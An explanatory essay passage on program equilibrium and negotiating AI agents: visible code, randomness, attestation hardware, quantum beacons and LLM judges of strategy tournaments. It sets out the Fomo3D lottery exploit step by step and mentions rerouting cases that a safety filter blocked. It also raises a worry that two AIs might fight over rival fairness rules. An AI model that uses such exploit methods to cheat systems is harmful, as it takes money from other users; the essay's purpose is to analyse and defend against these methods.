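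But the ranking depends on the scoring. When scores are in plain units, sharing only moves 30 from one player to the other without adding to the total. Selfish then rises from last place to third, and Mirror falls to a tie for fourth. Glass finds the same boundary in a model of how the strategies would spread. Conditional sharing wins if half the prize is worth more than half as much as the whole prize, and taking wins if it is worth less. Two firms dividing ordinary sums of money would be close to that boundary, though most negotiations create a surplus in some other way.

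Cooperation coalition and Chivalry took from each other. The coalition takes from Generous to discourage people from subsidising takers, and from Chivalry for being too lenient. Chivalry takes from anyone who would exploit Generous, including the coalition. Glass suggests that a first contact between two civilisations could fail in this way. The conflict also resembles the worry that two AIs might fight because one defines fairness by the Nash solution and the other by Kalai–Smorodinsky. In each case, both sides have visible, conditional and well-intentioned strategies, and each correctly sees that the other breaks its rules.

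### When the reader decides the outcome

Two other models judged the same 81 cases. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 79 of them, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. A safety filter blocked eight of Fable 5's cases, and another Claude model judged those. Every decision in the original results had the support of at least two of the three judges.

The disputed cases all depended on how a strategy treats third parties. In two of them, the judge decided that Anti-exploiter and Universalizability are so generous that the coalition should punish them, although both take from Selfish. If it had ruled the other way on these two cases and all other rulings had stayed the same, Anti-exploiter and Universalizability would each have gained 3.43 points and tied with Mirror for first place. The coalition would have dropped to 57.65, level with Chivalry. An error rate of a few percent can therefore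 change which strategy wins.

Being misread also lowers a strategy's payoff about five times as much as misreading another strategy does, because a lost share reduces it by 3.43 and an unnecessary gift by 0.68. An author so has good reason to write a strategy that nobody can misunderstand, much as DupocBot rewards programmers for writing code that others can prove things about.

Each Mirror shares if the other would, so when two Mirrors meet, mutual sharing and mutual taking both fit the rule. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, because each searches for a proof that the other will, but Mirror's document specifies no such procedure. All three judges chose sharing, and in a related case Claude Opus 4.6 explained this by comparing Mirror to tit for tat and calling it cooperative in nature. That is a sensible guess about the author's intent, but the document doesn't require it.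 The nicer-sounding CupodBot defects against its own copy, so good intentions are a poor guide to what a self-referring rule does. The judge's answer can't be wrong here only because the rules of the game make it binding. Two firms whose agents used different models to read each other would have no such guarantee.

### Language models and dice

None of these experiments used true randomness. Duclaux and colleagues' programs are all deterministic, and so are the nine written strategies. The random entries of 2013 came closest to using randomness to hide a move, since a program that simulated one of them got a new random draw that might not match the entry's move in the real game. But even predicting such an entry perfectly would gain a player nothing in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because defecting is the best reply to either move.

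An agent built on a language model also needs a way to randomise. The model computes a probability for each possible next word (or piece of a word), and a separate routine draws one, normally with pseudorandom numbers. This can go wrong in two ways when the other side can inspect the agent.

A language model asked to choose moves at random may use the wrong probabilities. Suppose it is meant to play rock-paper-scissors evenly but chooses rock 40% of the time and the other two moves 30% each. An opponent who knows this can always play paper, which wins 40% of the time and loses 30%, for an average gain of 0.1 per round. An opponent who has the model, its instructions and the random seed used for sampling may also be able to predict each move.

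A developer can fix both problems by having the agent call a quantum dice device and use a few lines of ordinary code to convert the roll into a move. The agent must then make that move, which is harder to guarantee for a language model than for a short program because the model can see the roll and reconsider. It would be safer for a short program to make the final move without passing the roll back to the model.

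How closely a particular model can follow a required set of odds has to be tested, and the result may change with each new model. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found lower accuracy on programs that use chance, but that result concerns a different skill, working out another program's odds. A model might be good at that and bad at producing its own odds, or the reverse.

### From cooperation to bargaining

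The games in these experiments also leave out most of what makes negotiation hard. "Cooperate" means the same thing to both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a dictator who shares always gives half. Players never have to choose among the 1,001 ways to divide $10 to the cent. The experiments therefore provide evidence about whether agents will keep to a cooperative outcome, but very little about which one they will pick.

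The flour deal would make a suitable experiment. Language-model agents could play the bakery and the café, each able to read the other's real instructions, and one of them could have a hardware dice device. According to the earlier models, a bakery that faces Yudkowsky's acceptance rule should make fair offers unless it can foresee the café's rolls. In a similar test of Kovařík and colleagues' trust game, Alice should stop paying for inspections once the robot has dice she can't predict.

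The predictions assume that agents choose their best reply, but a language model may not. A model that has learned from human writing that an even split is polite might offer $5 regardless of its information about the other side's dice. An experimenter would first have to check that the agents respond to simple incentives, for example that they ask for $3 when facing a program that always demands $7.

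## What deployed systems can show

Programs on the Ethereum blockchain have handled real money for years, and they come close to the theorists' idea of visible code. A smart contract is a program that holds funds and pays them out by its own rules. As Qian, He and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Random Number in Ethereum Smart Contract*, explain, its code sits on a public record, nobody can change it once it is there, and the network runs it exactly as written. It binds its owner as much as anyone else. (A contract can still hand decisions to a second contract that the owner is free to replace, so a reader has to check for that too.)

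Contracts can also inspect each other's code. One Ethereum instruction returns a hash of the code at another address, so CliqueBot's test for an identical program would take only a few lines. But a contract controls nothing outside the blockchain, so it could divide the $10 of flour money but couldn't make the supplier deliver the flour.

### A lottery that players could predict

A smart contract cannot keep a random seed secret, because anyone can read its stored data, even the variables its programmer marked "private". The gambling game Fomo3D, popular in the summer of 2018, ran into this problem.

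Players bought "keys" with ether, Ethereum's currency, and the last buyer before a timer ran out won the main prize. The game also had a small lottery, called the airdrop, which the research group SECBIT Labs described in a post on HackerNoon. The chance of winning started at zero and rose by 0.1 percentage points with each purchase of at least 0.1 ether. For each draw, the contract hashed the buyer's address with public facts about the current block of transactions, such as its number and timestamp. The buyer won if the last three digits of the result were below a counter.

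The software company Apriorit explained how to beat it:

1. Write a contract that contains a copy of the lottery's formula. It runs in the same block as the purchase, so it gets the same number as Fomo3D.
2. If the number wins, buy a key.
3. If it loses, create another contract. The new one has a different address and therefore gets a different number.

Apriorit estimated that an attacker could try up to 80 times in one transaction. With 80 tries, the attacker would win about 55% of the time when an ordinary buyer had a 1% chance, and almost always when the buyer had a 10% chance. The ordinary buyer also had to pay for a key before seeing the result, while the attacker paid only for computation until a winning number came up.

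Fomo3D's developers had tried to keep programs out by having their contract reject any buyer whose address contained code. But Ethereum stores a new contract's code only after its setup routine has finished, so a contract could pass the check by buying its key during setup, when its code was running but not yet visible at its address.

Péter Szilágyi made the flaw in Fomo3D public on July 23, 2018, and Apriorit pointed to a transaction that already seemed to exploit it. Qian and colleagues put the loss at $2 million. *A Survey on Ethereum Systems Security* (2019) and *Security Analysis of Ponzi Schemes in Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2025) both attribute the attack to the same predictable calculation. The winners of the main prize used a different method, crowding out other buyers with expensive transactions. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2018-17968 Detail* records the same mistake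 in another gambling game, RuletkaIo, and Qian and colleagues' detection tool found 44,264 transactions that attacked weak random numbers.

The Fomo3D attackers used pure-strategy simulation to win real money at almost no cost. In the flour deal, the bakery used the same method to average $7.21 against a café with a visible seed. The Fomo3D case is strong evidence that people will exploit predictable randomness, but it is little evidence about bargaining, because Fomo3D couldn't change its terms in response.

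Developers can replace such draws in several ways. The player and the contract's operator can each commit to a hidden number and reveal it later, as in coin flipping by telephone. A contract can also record the purchase first and then use the hash of the block that contains it, which doesn't exist yet when the player pays. SECBIT Labs recommended this method, and the card game Gods Unchained used it. Qian and colleagues warn, however, that whoever produces the block can influence the hash. Or the contract can buy its numbers from an outside service such as Chainlink. Sherlock's *Understanding the "Insecure Randomness" Vulnerability* reports that in 2023 researchers found that a Chainlink customer could keep requesting numbers until a favourable one arrived. Chainlink fixed the flaw and paid a $300,000 reward.

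These methods work without quantum randomness. They prevent anyone from knowing the random number until the player has committed, and they fail when someone can influence the number or request another.

### Published weights and the program that runs

A competent reader can tell what a short contract will do by reading its code, but can't do the same with a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Someone who has the weights can run the model and compute the probability of each possible next word, but only for one conversation at a time, and a negotiation can unfold in far more ways than anybody could test. The agent's behavior also depends on its instructions, memory and tools. The same model will bargain differently if its instructions include "never accept less than $7".

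Whoever reads the code must also know that the published agent is the one bargaining. Otherwise the café could show the bakery a mild agent and negotiate with a greedy one. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem involves this kind of secret substitution, and if both sides can do it, reading code makes no new agreements enforceable.

Secure hardware offers a partial solution. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that even the computer's owner can't look into or tamper with, as long as the protection holds. It can also identify the program inside it to an outsider, which is called remote attestation:

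1. The processor computes a hash of the program as it loads.
2. It signs the hash with a key that the owner can't extract.
3. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the published program.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests in which Nvidia's Hopper chips lost at most 7% of their performance when running in this protected mode, so the method is practical for language models.

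A valid attestation proves which program is running on genuine hardware. Checking the hash of the café's network doesn't help the bakery understand it, though. Nor does the attestation prove that the program's inputs are true or, unless the program itself controls the money, that the café will honour the result. The bakery also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Schlegel and Sun list attacks that extract secrets from the timing of memory operations, from the order in which a program uses memory, and from work that a processor does in advance on a guess. If an attacker extracts the signing key, attestations from that chip prove nothing. *VET Your Agent* (2025) cites *SGX.Fail*, a survey of failures in Intel's version of this hardware.

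Attestation can also let an agent show its program without showing its memory. The café could prove that it follows Yudkowsky's acceptance rule while the hardware hides the random seed. Ordinary pseudorandom numbers would then deter low offers as effectively as quantum random numbers. This fails if somebody breaks the hardware. It also fails if the café can restart the program until it gets a random number it likes, which was the flaw in Chainlink's service.

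Engineers have begun to design such checks for agents. In *InterSAGE* (2026), two agents challenge each other to prove their identities before dealing, either directly or through a trusted service. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) describes Omega, a system in which an agent's messages carry a cryptographic commitment to its full software configuration, so its partners can check more than the base model. Another system, BlockA2A, adds a public ledger of what each agent did.

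### Bargaining over a secret inside the hardware

*NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a more practical arrangement similar to DiGiovanni and Clifton's sealed box, in which copies of agents share secrets and reveal only what they agreed to. The paper applies secure hardware to the problem of an inventor who has to explain an idea to sell it, but gives the idea away by explaining it.

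Suppose an invention is worth $100,000 with an investor's help and $40,000 without it. If the inventor explains it, the investor can use it without paying. So the inventor stays silent and earns $40,000 alone, while the investor gets nothing. Secure hardware lets each side send an agent into a protected area, where the inventor's agent reveals everything and the two agents bargain. The hardware releases the invention and the payment together if they agree, and deletes the whole conversation if they don't. Stephenson and colleagues assume the Nash bargaining solution, which divides the $60,000 gain evenly, so the investor pays $70,000 and keeps $30,000. They prove that, with perfect agents and secure enough hardware, full disclosure at this price is the only equilibrium outcome.

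They also ask how valuable a secret the hardware can protect. Suppose the inventor splits the secret among several providers so that any k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each breach is detectable with probability p and a provider that gets caught pays a penalty C, the secret is safe up to a value of

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)^k) / (1 − p)^k.

With p = 10% and C = $1 million, the formula gives about $111,000 for one provider and $3.5 million for five. (An intermediate step in the paper uses a different detection probability, which doesn't lead to this formula.) For a more valuable invention, the inventor reveals only a part worth that much.

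The agents may also make mistakes. The investor can limit overpayment by giving its agent a fixed budget, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. But a budget also commits the investor to a maximum price, and the hardware that protects the secret doesn't stop the two sides from racing to commit first. An investor who sends an agent with only $45,000 might get the invention for that price, because the inventor would earn only $40,000 alone. Stephenson and colleagues reply that the inventor could reveal less or insist on seeing the budget first.

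Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models would use this protection sensibly. Ten models each played an inventor's agent answering a buyer's question about ten inventions. Claude Opus 4.6, which was also one of the ten, scored how much each answer revealed, from 0 to 1. The hardware was imaginary, and only the evidence about it varied:

| What the agent learned | Average disclosure |
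|---|---|
| **It is not in secure hardware** | 0.303 |
| **It is in secure hardware, with no proof** | 0.445 |
| **The same, and an attestation check passes** | 0.468 |
| **The same, and the check fails** | 0.091 |

Every model revealed less after a failed check than with no check. A claim of security without proof increased disclosure by almost half, and adding proof made little difference on average. But models reacted very differently to the proof. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell from 0.569 to 0.163. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, model players that could negotiate in such protected sessions formed fewer and weaker alliances than players that couldn't.

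Stephenson and colleagues' theorem assumes an inventor who reveals everything once it is safe, and these models didn't behave that way. Newer models may do better. Taking the decision to reveal away from the model would still be safer, because the model receives an attestation only as text, which a dishonest host can fake. A short conventional program could check the attestation's signature and give the model the secret only if the check succeeds.

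### A public beacon

Quantum randomness poses a similar problem of trust. A café may own a quantum device, but the bakery can't tell from a list of the device's numbers whether it measured photons or replayed a file. Statistical tests don't settle the question, because good pseudorandom numbers pass them too.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the University of Colorado Boulder run a public randomness service, the Colorado University Randomness Beacon (CURBy). *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in June 2025) describes how it works. A source sends entangled photons to two stations about 110 metres apart. While the photons are travelling, each station randomly chooses one of two measurement angles. Both stations record their results before light could carry one station's choice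 to the other. As in the CHSH game, there is a limit to how often results prepared in advance can match the required pattern. The measured results match it more often than that, so nobody can have fixed them all beforehand.

The experiment makes about 15 million such measurements in a minute. Computers at the university then extract 512 nearly perfect random bits from the results, using a seed from a separate organisation. Each participant publishes hashes of its work in linked records, so nobody can alter a step later without the others noticing. In the first 40 days, the process succeeded in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts.

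The certificate doesn't depend on a detailed model of the photon source, but it assumes that nothing travels faster than light, that the stations choose their angles independently of the devices, and that the clocks and recorders are accurate and secure. Someone who can't visit the laboratory has to take the last two assumptions on trust.

NIST suggests using the beacon for jury selection, audits and public lotteries. It could also be used in the flour deal. The bakery could make a final offer, and the café could then accept or refuse according to the first set of bits measured afterwards. Even if the bakery could read the café's entire memory, it couldn't predict the bits, because they wouldn't exist yet, and the café couldn't choose them. The firms would usually wait three and a half to five and a half minutes for the result. The same bits could decide which firm gets the early delivery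 slot. But because the beacon publishes the bits, they can't conceal a move in rock-paper-scissors from an opponent who moves after publication.

### Random numbers from a computer nobody trusts

A different method certifies random numbers from a remote quantum computer whose operator may be dishonest. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues tried it over the internet on Quantinuum's 56-qubit H2-1 and reported the results in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor* (*Nature*, 2025).

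1. The customer sends the computer a stream of randomly generated quantum circuits.
2. For each circuit, the computer has to return one 56-bit result quickly. A circuit makes some results likelier than others, and only running or simulating it shows which.
3. The customer later calculates the true probabilities for a sample of the circuits on supercomputers and scores the results. A perfect device scores about 1, and results unrelated to the circuits score about 0.

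The H2-1 took 2.154 seconds per result on average, while the Frontier supercomputer would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one circuit. The score was 0.32, just above the required 0.3. From 30,010 results, or about 1.7 million bits, Liu and colleagues certified 71,313 bits of randomness. The share is about 4% because they counted only the randomness that even a cheat would have had to supply.

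The guarantee holds only against an operator who either runs a circuit honestly or simulates it with the best methods known at the time. The customer's circuits must also be unpredictable, since an operator who knew them in advance could prepare the answers. An agent with a visible seed therefore can't use this method to get its first unpredictable number. Scoring the sample of 1,522 results also takes about 35 hours at the speed of the supercomputers in the experiment, which is too much computing for a $10 deal.

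A follow-up experiment on Quantinuum's newer Helios machine gave a cheat much less time to respond (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025, *Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states*). The customer sent a circuit piece by piece and revealed how to measure the result only at the end. The answer arrived about 30 milliseconds later on average. Light can travel at most 4,500 km and back in that time, so a cheat would have to be within that distance as well as fast. The score rose to 0.586. The customer could also turn flawed random numbers into nearly perfect ones, as long as the flawed numbers stayed private.

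A high score does not by itself prove that a result is random. Bhateja, Esmaili and Mantri (2026), in *Tight Query Lower Bounds for Quantum Sampling*, point out that a device could score very well by always returning the likeliest result, which anyone who knew the circuit could predict. On their scale, guessing scores 1 and an honest device scores about 2, while a device that always returned the likeliest result would score about 42 with 60 qubits. They prove that finding such results is hard in a simplified model, where a device can use a random quantum state or function but can't look inside the process that produces it. To beat the honest score by a fixed amount, the device would have to use that process a number of times that grows as the cube root of the number of possible results. For 60 qubits, that cube root is about a million. An efficient device that comes very close to the honest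 score must produce almost as many unpredictable bits as it has qubits.

This is the strongest guarantee so far for a single result, but it doesn't yet cover the experiments, because the H2-1 scored 1.32 and Helios 1.586 on the same scale, well short of 2, and because real circuits aren't sealed boxes. *General framework for anticoncentration and linear cross-entropy benchmarking* (2026) notes that ordinary computers have efficiently faked this kind of score in some experimentally relevant cases. *Has quantum advantage been achieved?* (2026) discusses circuits with an unusually likely result that only the customer knows, which would make checking take less computation, but says their security assumptions remain poorly tested.

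### Agents that already negotiate

Language-model agents normally use pseudorandom numbers rather than a certified random number generator or a public randomness beacon. Whoever runs the software that generates these numbers, such as the company operating a commercial service, can control or record the seed. The other side of a negotiation usually can't see the seed, so even with the model's weights and the agent's full instructions, it can calculate only the probability of each reply.

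Researchers often fix the random seed so that others can repeat their work. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for individual users, runs published models with the same schedule of seeds for every negotiation. Someone with the same models, prompts, software and seeds could in principle predict an agent's replies, although small rounding differences between machines can change a word. Fixing seeds is good practice in a test, but it would be a serious weakness in an agent that needed its random choices to be unpredictable.

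Visible code is not standard either. *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations* (2026) describes the decision logs of current agent systems as mostly informal text that nobody can verify, and proposes tamper-evident records instead. *VET Your Agent* presents a prototype trading agent, VeriTrade, whose decisions come with a verified record of how the software ran. Such a record shows how the agent reached its decisions, but a partner relying on a conditional commitment needs to know how the agent would have responded to a different offer.

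None of the agent systems described here combines a decision rule that both sides can read with a source of randomness that both can trust. Even if such systems existed, their completed deals would be weak evidence for the theorems, because no program carries out a punishment in a program equilibrium. If the bakery and the café split the $10 evenly a thousand times, their programs might be deterring larger demands, or the agents might simply favour even splits. An observer could distinguish these explanations by submitting a program that demands $7 and seeing how the other side responds.
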